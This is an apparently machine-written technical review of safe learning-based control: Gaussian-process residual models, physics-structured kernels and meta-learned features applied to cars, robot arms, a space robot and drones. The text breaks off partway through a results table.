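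Hewing and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated underwater vehicle that has three state variables (pitch angle, vertical velocity and pitch velocity) and one rudder. A linear model describes the vehicle well near level travel. The model's error comes from friction with the water, so g takes only the two velocities as inputs. The vehicle had to change its pitch without letting it fall more than 10 degrees below the target. A linear controller without the GP broke this limit at both changes of target, and the controller with the GP kept to it better. The method is not certified, because it approximates the predicted states by normal distributions, "at the cost of strict guarantees".

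### From five inputs to three in a car

*Learning Based MPC for Autonomous Driving Using a Low Dimensional Residual Model* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same form to a car. The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which at every step plans a few seconds ahead with the model, carries out the first action and plans again. The state consists of the car's position, heading, forward speed v_x, sideways speed v_y, yaw rate ω (how fast it turns), torque T and steering angle δ. Position and heading follow from the velocities by geometry, and Li and colleagues assume that the torque and steering follow their commands accurately, so only the equations for v_x, v_y and ω can be wrong. Earlier controllers usually gave the GP five inputs: v_x, v_y, ω, δ and T.

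Li and colleagues shortened this list by asking where the errors originate. A workshop can measure the car's mass, dimensions, inertia and air drag, and these hardly change during a drive. The forces between tyres and road are much harder to model. The nominal model computes a tyre's sideways force from its slip angle, the angle between the direction in which the wheel points and the direction in which it moves. For the front and rear wheels, the slip angles are

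α_f = δ − arctan((v_y + l_f ω)/v_x),

α_r = arctan((l_r ω − v_y)/v_x),

where l_f and l_r are the distances from the centre of gravity to the axles. An error in the sideways force should therefore depend mainly on the slip angle, and an error in the driving force mainly on the torque. Since the two forces also affect each other, Li and colleagues let every error depend on all three quantities, z = (α_f, α_r, T).

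The derivation needs one approximation to avoid making the steering angle δ a fourth input, because tyre forces enter the equations of motion through δ. Li and colleagues assume that δ is small, so that cos δ is about 1 and the terms with sin δ are negligible. At a steering angle of 0.13 radians, or about 7 degrees, the equation for forward speed then omits a term equal to 13% of any error in the front tyres' sideways force.

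This restriction lets measurements from one situation apply to others. Suppose a car drives through a hairpin of radius 20 m at 10 m/s, and later through a wide bend of radius 80 m at 20 m/s. The sideways acceleration is 5 m/s² in both cases, so the tyres need the same sideways forces and have the same slip angles. A GP with five inputs treats these as distant points because the speed, yaw rate and steering angle all differ. A GP with three inputs treats them as the same point if the torque is equal. Data from the slow hairpin then narrow the band for the fast bend, where a mistake would do more damage. If the error does depend on speed, the band will be too narrow for the fast bend. For example, a drag coefficient that is 10% too low causes four times as much error at 20 m/s as at 10 m/s, but z is the same in both cases.

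Li and colleagues tested the controller in simulation and on a real car, each time with a GP trained on 100 points:

| | Simulation: nominal model | Simulation: with GP | Real car: nominal model | Real car: with GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lap time (s) | 119.63 | 104.85 | 136.38 | 131.40 |
| Error in sideways speed (0.01 m/s) | 10.64 | 1.67 | 4.40 | 1.57 |
| Error in yaw rate (0.01 rad/s) | 2.03 | 0.66 | 1.88 | 0.87 |

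The simulated lap time with the GP is from the sixth lap, after five rounds of learning. The real car drove one lap with each controller, at no more than 10 m/s and half of the available grip. The model errors in each pair of columns come from the same lap, so the improvement in prediction is clear. Li and colleagues do not report the errors for forward speed, whose equation a wrong drag coefficient would affect. They also did not run a GP with five inputs on the same data, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from using fewer inputs.

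### What fewer inputs save

On a grid with 20 points per axis, covering five inputs takes 3.2 million points, while covering three takes 8,000. According to *A Tutorial on Gaussian Process Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (2024), preparing an exact GP with n points takes on the order of n³ operations, and storing its matrix takes on the order of n² numbers. The matrix fills about half a gigabyte for 8,000 points but would fill about 82 terabytes for 3.2 million, and preparing the larger GP would take 64 million times as many operations.

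Nobody trains a GP on such a grid, but if the 100 training points that Li and colleagues used were arranged as one, they would give 4.6 points per axis in three dimensions and only 2.5 in five. Li and colleagues also reduced the region to cover by limiting the total tyre force, each slip angle and the difference between the two slip angles, and they excluded data outside these limits. As a result, the GP has no training data on tyres that are losing their grip. The car can still enter that region, because the limits are soft and the planner can exceed them for a penalty.

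Using fewer inputs also strengthens the guarantee. With five inputs and a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, the exploration theorem by Berkenkamp and colleagues may never guarantee any progress. With three inputs it eventually does, but slowly, because the ratio n/γ² grows as n^0.25 and doubling it takes 16 times as much data.

### What other racing controllers learn from

Racing controllers differ widely in the inputs they give the GP. *Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars* (Hewing, Liniger and Zeilinger, 2017) uses all six state variables and both controls. With the full GP of 350 data points, each planning step took 105 ms on average, but the controller had to act every 30 ms. A sparse GP with ten points placed along the previously planned path cut the time to 12 ms. A GP can thus be made fast enough without changing its inputs, but using ten local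 points does not reduce the data needed to cover the input space.

*BAYESRACE* (Jain, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) drops position and heading and keeps six inputs: the three velocities, the steering angle, its rate of change and the motor command. *Learning-based model predictive control with moving horizon state estimation for autonomous racing* (Kebbati, Rauh and colleagues, 2025) also uses six inputs, but they include the car's position and heading on the track. Tyre forces do not depend on position on a uniform surface. But if the car takes each corner in much the same way, the GP can use position as a substitute for the yaw rate and sideways speed, which the paper's simplified model leaves out. What it learns this way is of little use on another track.

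Two controllers from 2026 do not use the shorter list of inputs. *Track-centric Iterative Learning for Global Trajectory Optimization in Autonomous Racing* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the three velocities, the acceleration and the steering angle. *MAP2* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the steering command instead of the motion model and gives the GP seven inputs, including the measured accelerations. One of the seven, the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel, can be calculated from two of the others.

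| Controller | GP inputs | Test | Without GP | With GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 3 | real car | 136.4 s | 131.4 s |
| Nam and colleagues | 5 | simulation | 11.2 s | 9.8 s |
| Kebbati and colleagues | 6 | simulation | 2.40 m/s | 2.51 m/s |
| Huang and colleagues | 7 | 1:10-scale car | 6.83 s | 6.76 s |
| Hewing and colleagues | 8 | simulation | 9.45 s | 8.67 s |

The figures are lap times, except in the third row, which gives average speeds. The gains show no pattern by number of inputs, which is unsurprising because the cars, tracks and nominal models all differ. The figures for Nam and colleagues come from one example scenario in which the GP only helped the car follow a fixed path. When they also used the GP to choose the path, the lap took 8.75 s, and the average gain over 15 scenarios was 20.7%.

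These experiments provide little evidence of certified safety. Li and colleagues leave no margin for the GP's uncertainty in their constraints, and Jain and colleagues use only the GP's mean. Nam and colleagues prove a theorem about lap time. Huang and colleagues raised the speed from test to test until the car crashed. The miniature race cars did keep a margin of one standard deviation from the edge of the track for the first half of each planned path. Under the lemma their controller relies on, this margin guarantees only a 39% chance of staying on the track at each step, although the chance would be about 84% for a single straight edge. The margin and the better model still helped in practice. In 200 simulated runs with noise, the controller without a GP lost the track completely eight times, while the controllers with a GP coped well with the noise.

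### Known formulas with unknown coefficients

Sometimes an engineer knows the form of the residual and lacks only the numbers in it. The pendulum's residual, for example, is a sum of three known functions, sin ψ − ψ, ψ̇ and u, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient. In general,

g(z) = θ₁φ₁(z) + … + θₚφₚ(z),

where the functions φ are known and only the p coefficients θ have to be learned. With a normal prior on the coefficients, this is a GP whose kernel is built from the φ. The information gain then grows only as (p/2) ln n, whatever the number of inputs. With three coefficients, doubling the data adds at most about 1.04 to it. The degree-2 polynomial kernel that fitted the test system of Tonini and colleagues perfectly is a kernel of this kind.

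The drawback of a fixed formula is that measurements in one place determine the function everywhere. With a squared exponential kernel, the band widens again away from the data, but with a fixed formula it can remain narrow far outside the measured range. For example, the sideways force on a tyre is nearly proportional to the slip angle when the angle is small, but it saturates at larger angles. Suppose an engineer fits a single coefficient to 100 measurements at slip angles of up to 0.05 radians, with noise of 2% of the load on the tyre. With the front-tyre parameters that Huang and colleagues measured, the fitted line predicts a force of 1.92 times the load at 0.3 radians, with a band of ±0.04 for β = 2, while their tyre formula gives 0.84 times the load. The error is about 25 times the half-width of the band, and it is dangerous because the controller would rely on more than twice the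 grip that the car has.

Evangelisti and Hirche (2022) add in *Physically Consistent Learning of Conservative Lagrangian Systems with Gaussian Processes* that methods of this type become infeasible as the dynamics grow more nonlinear and coupled, as in soft robots, aircraft and ships. When physics suggests neither a formula nor a list of features, data from earlier tasks may supply them.

### Kernels built from an energy function

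Between a fixed formula and a free function lies a kernel that allows any motion consistent with a law of mechanics. In classical mechanics, the forces on a system without friction follow from one scalar function, the Lagrangian L, which is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. For joint positions q and torques τ,

τ = d/dt(∂L/∂q̇) − ∂L/∂q.

Evangelisti and Hirche put a GP on L instead of on the torques. The right side is linear in L, and a linear operation on a GP gives another GP, so the torques also follow a GP. Its kernel comes from applying that operation to the kernel of L, once in each argument.

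Learning the kinetic and potential energy of an arm with N joints, instead of its torques, reduces the number of inputs from 3N to N. The torques are N functions of the joint positions, velocities and accelerations. The kinetic energy is ½ q̇ᵀM(q)q̇, where q is the vector of joint positions and M is the inertia matrix. The unknowns are therefore the N(N + 1)/2 distinct entries of M and the potential energy, all of which depend only on the positions. An arm with two joints requires four functions of two variables instead of two functions of six. At 20 points per axis, the grid for each function has 400 points instead of 64 million.

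Evangelisti and Hirche prove that the motion predicted by the GP's mean conserves energy and keeps the equilibrium in the right place. They also bound the probability that the estimated M fails to be positive definite, which would imply negative kinetic energy. Their example is a simulated two-link arm. An ordinary GP guarantees none of these properties. For an oscillator with unit mass and stiffness, an error of −0.01 in the friction coefficient makes the predicted energy double within about 11 swings.

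Real machines have friction, which the original method excludes. *Exponentially Stable Projector-based Control of Lagrangian Systems with Gaussian Processes* (2024) adds a second GP for it. *Structure-Preserving Gaussian Processes Via Discrete Euler-Lagrange Equations* (2026) also covers systems that gain or lose energy, and it learns them from position measurements alone.

Port-Hamiltonian models include friction from the start. They have the form

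ẋ = (J − R)∇H(x) + Gu,

where H is the stored energy, J describes how energy moves between parts of the system, R how friction removes it and G how the inputs supply it. Because J is skew-symmetric (Jᵀ = −J) and R is positive semidefinite, the energy can never rise faster than the inputs supply it. According to *PFEM-GP-dPHS* (2025), Beckers and colleagues introduced the GP version in 2022. *Data-driven Bayesian Control of Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (2023) explains the division of labour: a GP models H, and the unknown parameters of J, R and G become hyperparameters. *A Structure-Preserving Kernel Method for Learning Hamiltonian Systems* (2024) gives the reason this works in the frictionless case, which is that taking a gradient and multiplying by a fixed matrix are both linear. *Structure-Aware Spatial Kernels for Gaussian Process Distributed Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (2026) applies the idea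 to systems that extend through space, such as soft robots.

The port-Hamiltonian form is more practical for safe exploration, where a certificate needs a band around the next state. Because ẋ is linear in H, a GP over H gives a GP over ẋ. In the Lagrangian form, the GP describes torques, and computing the acceleration requires the inverse of M, so the acceleration no longer follows a GP.

Neither form gives a safety certificate by itself. The theorems show that the learned model obeys the law of energy, but a model can conserve energy and still have the wrong mass. Constructing a band that contains the true system again requires a norm bound, this time on the energy function. *Structure-Aware Spatial Kernels* starts from the squared exponential kernel, for which no finite bound exists even for a simple moving mass, because the kinetic energy p²/2m is a polynomial in the momentum p. Evangelisti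 and Hirche avoid this problem for the velocities by building the quadratic form into the kernel, but it returns for any constant part of the inertia matrix unless the prior mean contains exactly that constant.

### The certificate still covers the full state

Giving g fewer inputs makes it easier to learn, but the certificate still has to hold for every state the system can reach. A GP that learns only the pendulum's friction has one input, yet the Lyapunov test still has to check the same 10,000 combinations of angle and velocity. The safety constraint may even involve variables that are not inputs to g. For example, a car must stay on the track, but its position is not one of g's three input features.

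Errors in the learned equations also affect the results of the exact ones. The controller by Li and colleagues plans 80 steps of 50 ms, or four seconds. If the sideways acceleration is wrong by a constant 0.5 m/s² and nothing corrects the path, the car ends up 4 m from its predicted position, on a track 10 m wide. Tracking the uncertainty of all six state variables over 30 steps would have added 630 variables to the planner for the miniature race cars. To save time, the planner instead computed the uncertainty along the previously planned path, which is accurate only if the new path is similar.

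### Influences missing from the inputs

The confidence band is valid only if z contains everything that systematically affects the error. Li and colleagues name the road surface and the pressure, temperature and wear of the tyres as causes of error, but none of these is an input to their GP. The load on each tyre, which changes with passengers and luggage, is not an input either.

If a missing influence varies at random from one measurement to the next, the GP can treat it as noise. The noise level must be high enough to include it, and the controller needs an additional margin because the band covers only the average effect. But temperature and wear change slowly, so their effects do not average out. Suppose that 100 measurements at one slip angle, each with noise of 0.5 m/s², determine the sideways acceleration to within ±0.1 m/s² for β = 2. If wear later reduces the acceleration by 0.5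 m/s², the true value differs from the prediction by five times the band's half-width. More data from new tyres would narrow the band around the wrong value.

Mixing data from both conditions does not solve the problem. With equal numbers of measurements from new and worn tyres, the prediction lies halfway between the two true values, so it is wrong by 0.25 m/s² in either case. The band stays near ±0.1 m/s², even if the user refits the noise level to the more scattered data.

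One remedy is to discard old data. The underwater vehicle's controller kept only its 30 latest points, one every half second, so they covered the last 15 seconds. This lets the GP follow slow changes, but it also discards what was learned about velocities the vehicle has not visited recently. The theorem behind the band still does not cover such changes, because it assumes a fixed function. Another remedy is to measure the influence and add it to z, though this adds a dimension.

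Huang and colleagues deliberately changed a missing influence by fitting different tyres. They kept the steering table computed for the old tyres and retrained the GP on data from the new ones. At 70% of the ideal speed, the average distance from the intended path was 24% smaller than with an older controller that used the same table but had neither the GP nor the new planner. At 75%, the older controller crashed and the new one completed ten laps. Retraining therefore worked, but someone had to know that the tyres had changed and drive on them before the correction was available. Huang and colleagues did not report how the GP trained on the old tyres would have performed on the new ones, as would happen if a car's tyres changed unnoticed.

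## Learning the function space from earlier tasks

An engineer who cannot derive the form of a system's error from physics may still have data from similar systems, such as other pendulums from the same factory or earlier flights with other payloads. Meta-learning uses this data to choose the prior for a new task. Some methods, such as F-PACOH and SaMBO, carry over an entire GP prior. Others learn only which functions are possible, and this is then used to prove a confidence band for the new task. The proof assumes conditions on the earlier tasks and their data instead of relying on the engineer's guess about the kernel.

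### Choosing kernels from a list

Kassraie, Rothfuss and Krause (2022), in *Meta-Learning Hypothesis Spaces for Sequential Decision-making*, introduced a method of this kind called Meta-KeL. The engineer supplies p base kernels, and the true kernel must be a weighted sum of them:

k*(x, x′) = η₁k₁(x, x′) + … + ηₚkₚ(x, x′)

The weights η are unknown and nonnegative, and most may be zero. Each base kernel stands for a finite set of features, which are known functions of the input. For the pendulum, one kernel might contain the torque u, another the velocity ψ̇, and another the quadratic air drag ψ̇|ψ̇|. The past data consist of n measurements from each of m tasks. The functions in all past tasks and the new one must each have a norm of at most B under k*.

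Meta-KeL fits the weights and the past functions f₁, …, fₘ together by minimizing

(1/mn) Σₛ Σᵢ (yₛᵢ − fₛ(xₛᵢ))² + (ρ/2) Σₛ ‖fₛ‖² + (ρ/2) Σⱼ ηⱼ,

where yₛᵢ is measurement i in task s, ρ is a penalty that the user sets, and the norm is the one that belongs to the weights η. The first term favours a close fit, the second favours functions with small norms, and the third favours small weights.

The weights can be eliminated by hand. Let wⱼ contain the coefficients of kernel j's features in all m tasks. The terms that involve ηⱼ are then (ρ/2)(‖wⱼ‖²/ηⱼ + ηⱼ), which is smallest when ηⱼ = ‖wⱼ‖ and then equals ρ‖wⱼ‖. What remains is the minimization of

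(1/mn) ‖y − Φw‖² + ρ Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖,

where Φ contains the features at the measured inputs. Statisticians know this problem as the group lasso, and fast solvers for it exist. Because the penalty uses the length of wⱼ and not its square, it pushes short vectors all the way to zero. If the features are orthonormal over each task's data, for example, the solution shortens every wⱼ by ρm/2 and removes any kernel whose vector was shorter than that. A kernel stays or goes for all tasks at once.

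The penalty must be large enough to remove kernels that only appear to matter because of noise. In the orthonormal case with one past task, a kernel is kept if its typical coefficient per task exceeds 8.5σ/√n, where σ is the noise level. This assumes twenty one-feature kernels, a 10% risk of failure and the smallest ρ that the theory allows. With fifty tasks, the threshold falls to 2.8σ/√n. It never falls below 2σ/√n, so detecting a very weak effect requires more measurements per task, not just more tasks.

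### The recovery theorem and its rate

Under conditions on the past data, Kassraie and colleagues prove that the learned function space contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. The confidence band for the new task then has almost the usual form. B becomes B(1 + ε/2c), where c is the smallest total contribution of any relevant kernel to the past tasks. In place of the information gain γ stands a term that grows with the number of features in the selected kernels and with the logarithm of the number of measurements. The error ε is

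ε = 32σr / (κ²√(mn)) × F,

where r is the number of relevant kernels, κ measures how well the past data can tell the kernels apart, and F is a factor that approaches 1 as the number of tasks grows. The theorem applies once ε is at most c.

Kassraie and colleagues conclude that the band approaches the one for the true kernel at a rate of 1/√(mn), which would make measurements from a new task as useful as the same number of extra measurements in old tasks. But this conclusion treats κ as a constant. They define κ as a lower limit on ‖Φw‖/(√(mn)‖w‖) over coefficient vectors w that are concentrated on a few kernels. If w is non-zero in only one task, ‖Φw‖ is at most √n‖w‖, so κ cannot exceed 1/√m.

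With that limit, ε is at least 32σr√(m/n), which increases with the number of tasks. If the relevant kernels contribute about equally to every task, c increases at the same rate, so the ratio ε/c levels off and only more measurements per task can lower it further. For the theorem to apply, the typical coefficient of each relevant kernel must then be at least 32σr/√n. With five relevant kernels and 50 measurements per task, this is 23 times the noise level. More tasks still reduce F and the risk that noise leads to a wrong selection.

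### What the list and the past data must contain

The engineer has to list every relevant kernel, because Meta-KeL only selects among the kernels it receives and cannot add a missing one from data. If the new pendulum has air drag and the list has no drag kernel, the learned space contains no function with drag. The true residual then has no finite norm in that space, just as x² has none under the squared exponential kernel, so no value of B makes the band valid.

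A relevant kernel must also have had a detectable effect in the past tasks. If all the past pendulums swung slowly, drag hardly affected them, and the group lasso will remove the drag kernel along with the irrelevant ones. Kassraie and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that each relevant kernel's coefficients, taken over all past tasks, form a vector of length at least c. They call this assumption inevitable for recovering the right selection. The engineer cannot verify it from the same data, because an effect too small to detect looks the same as no effect.

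The condition on κ concerns features that resemble each other. At angles up to 0.1 radians, ψ and sin ψ differ by less than 0.0002, so measurements from that range cannot show which belongs in the kernel. At 1 radian they differ by 0.16. Past data collected under a strict safety constraint are likely to leave such features hard to tell apart, because the constraint kept the earlier systems in a small region.

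Dropping a relevant kernel is the more dangerous selection error because it makes the band invalid, and the learner may then, as Kassraie and colleagues put it, "incorrectly classify actions as safe". Keeping an irrelevant kernel makes the band wider than necessary, which slows exploration.

An engineer who distrusts the past data can keep all p kernels by using their average. The drawback is moderate. Kassraie and colleagues say that the norm of a function is p times larger under this kernel, but a norm scales with the inverse square root of the kernel's variance, so the factor is at most √p. If five of twenty kernels matter and have equal weights, the norm doubles. If each kernel has one feature, the number of features to learn also rises from five to twenty.

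It is less certain how much narrower the learned space is. Kassraie and colleagues state that Meta-KeL keeps at most 64r/(mnκ²) kernels. This bound cannot be right as stated, because with a single past task it eventually falls below one as the measurements become more varied, while the recovery theorem requires all r relevant kernels to remain.

### Meta-KeL against the true and the all-inclusive kernel

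The main experiment used functions of one variable between −1 and 1. The list had twenty kernels, each containing one Legendre polynomial, and the true kernel combined five of them, chosen at random. Kassraie and colleagues generated 50 past tasks with 50 measurements each. They set the norm of every function to 10 and the noise to 0.01, which is very small compared with the functions.

They then drew a new function, took four measurements of it and computed confidence intervals at 1,000 test points. Over 50 repetitions, the intervals from the learned kernel were well calibrated at every confidence level and nearly as narrow as those from the true kernel. The all-inclusive kernel gave much wider intervals, because determining a sum of twenty known polynomials takes twenty accurate measurements at different points, compared with five for a sum of five.

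The search found the function's maximum with all three kernels. It was about as fast with the learned kernel as with the true one, and slower with the all-inclusive kernel. The gap between the learned and true kernels shrank further as the number of past tasks rose to 1,000. On a two-variable version of the problem, a squared exponential kernel gave no advantage over the much simpler learned one.

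Kassraie and colleagues also tuned the two settings of GLMNET, a program that fits regression models, on 38 classification datasets. They used 25 of these as past tasks and replaced the polynomials with 500 random waves. With the learned kernel, they quickly found good settings for the remaining datasets, whereas they needed about 50 trials with a squared exponential kernel.

None of these searches had a safety constraint. In the synthetic tests, every function was generated from a kernel on the list, so the good calibration shows that the method works under its own assumptions, but not how well it works when the true kernel is missing. The intervals were ordinary GP quantiles, not the wider band from the theorem.

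### When tasks arrive one at a time

Meta-KeL takes the past data as given. In practice, an algorithm looking for good settings collects the data in each task, so they cluster around the optimum and may be too similar to estimate the kernel from. *Lifelong Bandit Optimization* (Schur, Kassraie and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with an algorithm called LIBO, which re-estimates the kernel after every task and gives the new estimate to whatever optimizer handles the next one.

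To keep the data informative, LIBO begins each task with some trials at settings drawn uniformly at random from the whole domain. If each task has n trials, task number s begins with about √n/s^(1/4) random ones. With 100 trials per task, that is ten in the first task and five in the sixteenth. LIBO estimates the kernel from the random trials alone. It solves the same group lasso problem, discards every kernel whose typical coefficient per task is below a threshold ω, and averages the rest with equal weights.

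The threshold leads to a stronger theorem than the one for Meta-KeL. If every relevant kernel has a typical coefficient of at least c, and ω is set to c/2, the selection is exactly right with probability at least

1 − p exp(−m(cκ²√n/(64σ) − 1)²),

provided that √n exceeds 64σ/(cκ²). Schur and colleagues define κ here without the factor that limited it to 1/√m. Additional tasks therefore reduce the failure probability exponentially, but only once each task has enough measurements. The user needs to know c to set the threshold.

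Schur and colleagues used far fewer measurements than this minimum in their experiments. Their synthetic test had 50 cosine kernels, five of them relevant, with noise of 0.1 and coefficients of at least 0.5. Five orthogonal cosines make κ² about 0.1 at best, so the theorem would require more than 16,000 measurements per task. The method received 30 past tasks with ten measurements each, and the optimizer's performance still quickly approached what it achieved with the true kernel. The method can therefore work with far fewer measurements than the theorem requires, but its success is then not guaranteed.

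In the lifelong test, LIBO at first performed like the all-inclusive kernel because it had no earlier tasks to learn from. After enough tasks, its losses grew no faster than those of an optimizer with the true kernel. Schur and colleagues prove that the extra loss per task tends to zero and grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate kernels, so a long list of candidates adds little loss. In a federated variant, each site keeps its own data and reports which kernels it would select, and a central server counts the votes. This could suit hospitals that cannot exchange patient records.

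LIBO cannot be used for safe exploration as it stands, because its random trials are chosen without regard to safety. It makes about 120 of these trials over the 20 tasks of the synthetic test. If a fifth of all settings were unsafe, about 24 of the trials would break the constraint. Restricting the random trials to the certified safe set would prevent this, but that set is small at first, and many features are hard to tell apart on a small set. The proof that random trials distinguish the kernels also covers only uniform sampling over the whole domain.

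### Features from a neural network

A list of kernels presupposes that someone can write one. ALPaCA, a method by Harrison, Sharma and Pavone, has a neural network learn the features instead. Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, turned it into a method for safe exploration. They write the next state as

x⁺ = h(x, u) + g(x, u, ξ) + noise,

where h is the nominal model and ξ contains hidden properties, such as the mass of a payload, that stay fixed during a task but differ between tasks. For each state variable, they model the residual as θᵀφ(x, u), where the network φ produces d features and θ contains d coefficients. The coefficients start from a normal prior with mean θ̄₀ and covariance σ²Λ₀⁻¹. This is a GP with the kernel σ²φ(z)ᵀΛ₀⁻¹φ(z′).

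Before deployment, ALPaCA trains the features and the prior together on trajectories from many systems. It adjusts both to maximize the probability the model assigns to each next state, given the earlier states of the same trajectory. This favors features that allow fast adaptation and a prior that is neither too wide nor too narrow. The trajectories can come from earlier operation or a simulator with randomized parameters.

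On the new system, the network stays fixed and only the coefficients change. If yᵢ is the nominal model's measured error at step i and φᵢ the features there, the update is

Λₜ = Λ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ

θ̄ₜ = Λₜ⁻¹(Λ₀θ̄₀ + Σᵢ φᵢyᵢ).

This is Bayesian linear regression, and its cost does not grow with the amount of data already collected. Lew and colleagues prove that, at all times at once, the true coefficients lie in the ellipsoid

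(θ − θ̄ₜ)ᵀΛₜ(θ − θ̄ₜ) ≤ βₜ²,

βₜ = σ[√(2 ln(√(det Λₜ/det Λ₀)/δ′)) + √(q λ_max(Λ₀)/λ_min(Λₜ))].

Here δ′ is the total allowed risk δ divided by twice the number of state variables, λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues, and q is the value that a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom exceeds with probability δ′. The first term allows for noise and the second for an error in the prior mean, which matters less as data accumulate.

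The pendulum's motor error shows how quickly this can work. In the true system, the wrong mass causes an error of −13.3u. Suppose earlier pendulums gave a prior for the coefficient of u with mean −5 and standard deviation 5, the noise is 0.5 rad/s², and δ′ = 0.05. Before any data, the formula gives a range of −27 to 17 for the coefficient. One measurement of −6.7 rad/s² at a torque of 0.5 newton-metres moves the estimate to −13.1 and narrows the range to between −16.4 and −9.7. As with any fixed formula, this measurement also narrows the band at torques the learner has never applied.

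### Capacity and calibration

The proof relies on two assumptions about the training, which Lew and colleagues label A2 and A3. A2, the capacity assumption, requires that for every possible system ξ, some choice of coefficients reproduces the residual exactly at every allowed state and input. A3, the calibration assumption, requires that for a randomly drawn system, the true coefficients lie inside the prior's ellipsoid with probability at least 1 − δ′.

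In the terms used for GPs, A2 requires the residual to lie in the function space and A3 supplies the norm bound. Unlike the usual B, which the engineer has to guess, this bound comes from training on earlier systems. Part of the stated probability therefore refers to the draw of the system rather than to the noise. If the new payload is one of the rare ones outside the ellipsoid, repeating the experiment with it will not average out the risk.

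No finite network will satisfy A2 exactly. Lew and colleagues show in an appendix that an approximation error of at most Δ enlarges the ellipsoid's radius by up to Δ√t after t measurements. Since Λₜ also grows with the data, the uncertainty about the coefficients would stop shrinking at a level determined by Δ. Lew and colleagues leave a safety theorem that accounts for this error to future work, and they set Δ to zero in their experiments.

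They also add a training penalty that favours features and priors with a small β. The penalty made the simulated robot reach its goal faster, but it rewards the network for small confidence sets. They note that this is safe only as long as A2 and A3 still hold, and they recommend checking both on held-out data before deployment.

### Exploring until the goal is safe

Lew and colleagues use the ellipsoid to plan entire paths. For a given sequence of inputs, they compute all the states the system could reach with any coefficients in the ellipsoid and any allowed disturbance. If some sequence keeps all these states within the constraints and ends at the goal, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot looks for a safe path that gathers as much information as possible and returns to an initial safe set. After following this path, it updates the coefficients and tries again. Their assumption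 A1 is that a known controller can keep every possible system inside that initial set.

The coefficients stay the same along each path, since a payload's weight does not change from one second to the next. This avoids much of the growth that made the ellipsoids of Koller and colleagues too large after five steps. The total risk δ covers the whole task, however long it takes, rather than each step separately.

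In the main simulation, a free-flying space robot had to carry an unknown payload past obstacles. The total mass was between 25 and 60 kg, and the centre of mass was up to 7.5 cm off centre in each direction. Lew and colleagues ran 250 random problems for each setting. A run succeeded if the robot met all constraints and reached the goal.

| Model of the residual | Exploration phases (low / high noise) | No collision (low / high noise) | Success (low / high noise) |
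|---|---|---|---|
| Learned features, δ = 0.1 | 2.3 / 2.4 | 97.6% / 92.4% | 93.2% / 90.0% |
| Learned features, δ = 0.2 | 2.4 / 2.3 | 95.6% / 91.6% | 93.6% / 89.6% |
| Learned features, δ = 0.5 | 2.2 / 2.0 | 94.8% / 87.6% | 93.2% / 82.8% |
| Random features, δ = 0.1 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 84.0% / 84.0% | 59.6% / 54.4% |
| Learned features, coefficients treated as known | 0 / 0 | 39.6% / 58.8% | 19.6% / 37.2% |

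Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced the theoretical β with a smaller number. Lew and colleagues could use their theoretical β directly, because a model with 32 features per state variable has a much smaller β than a typical GP. Their results agree with the guarantee of 1 − δ, but only barely at δ = 0.1 and high noise. The measured rate there was 90.0%, with a margin of error of 3.7 points, so the true rate could be above or below the guaranteed 90%.

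With low noise, about 7% of runs failed at every setting of δ. Lew and colleagues suspect that the failures come from how they compute the reachable states. They simulate a finite number of random coefficients and disturbances and take the region that the resulting states span, which can only underestimate the true region. If that is the cause, choosing δ = 0.01 would not have produced a 99% success rate.

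The random features provide the best evidence on what happens when A2 fails. Lew and colleagues replaced the network with 128 random waves and calibrated the prior so that A3 would hold. The robot collided in 16% of runs, although δ was 0.1. With the wrong function space, the model became overconfident, and the robot explored only once before heading for the goal, whereas with the learned features it explored more than twice on average.

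Lew and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot of about 16 kg that floats on air bearings over a granite table. The network's training data came from a simulator with random masses, inertias and table tilts. In the run they describe in detail, the robot first applied almost no force and learned the tilt of the table from its drift. It then learned its inertia from two stronger manoeuvres and reached the goal without breaking a constraint. A planner that ignored the uncertainty about the coefficients hit obstacles. They give no success rate for the real robot, but they report that noisy measurements and differences from the simulator sometimes made the coefficients swing widely. The robot then found no safe path to the goal and stayed near its starting region.

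### Learning only the error in the safety constraint

In *Model-Assisted Probabilistic Safe Adaptive Control With Meta-Bayesian Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) consider this approach needlessly complex. Their method uses a control barrier function b(x), which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The system stays safe if b never falls faster than a limit that tightens as the system nears the edge. A model error matters only through its effect on the rate of change of b, which is a single number however many state variables there are.

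Wang and colleagues therefore train features and a prior for this number alone, again with a neural network and Bayesian linear regression. The controller chooses its input with a quadratic program much like the one by Tonini and colleagues. In one illustration, a GP without prior knowledge and the pre-trained model received the same 10 or 20 points from a safe trajectory. The GP classified a large part of the safe region as unsafe, while the pre-trained model misclassified much less of it. In obstacle-avoidance simulations, the method outperformed a worst-case controller and one based on GPs.

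The learned number depends on the barrier function as well as the dynamics, so knowledge of it carries over only between tasks with similar constraints. The method also has its own version of A2, in which Wang and colleagues assume that whatever the features cannot explain behaves like zero-mean noise. A network that lacks a relevant feature makes systematic errors, which do not average out.

### Neural-Fly in strong wind

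The same split between fixed features and adaptive coefficients has worked well in real flight. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on twelve minutes of drone flight, two minutes at each of six wind speeds up to 6.1 m/s. The features describe how the aerodynamic force depends on the drone's motion, and the coefficients describe the current wind. During training, a second network learns to identify the wind from the features, and the first learns to prevent this, so that information about the wind ends up only in the coefficients. In flight, the drone updates the coefficients 50 times per second, using both its deviation from the path and the error in the predicted force.

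The drone then flew figures of eight in a wind tunnel. The table gives its mean distance from the intended path in centimetres:

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, no fast adaptation | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
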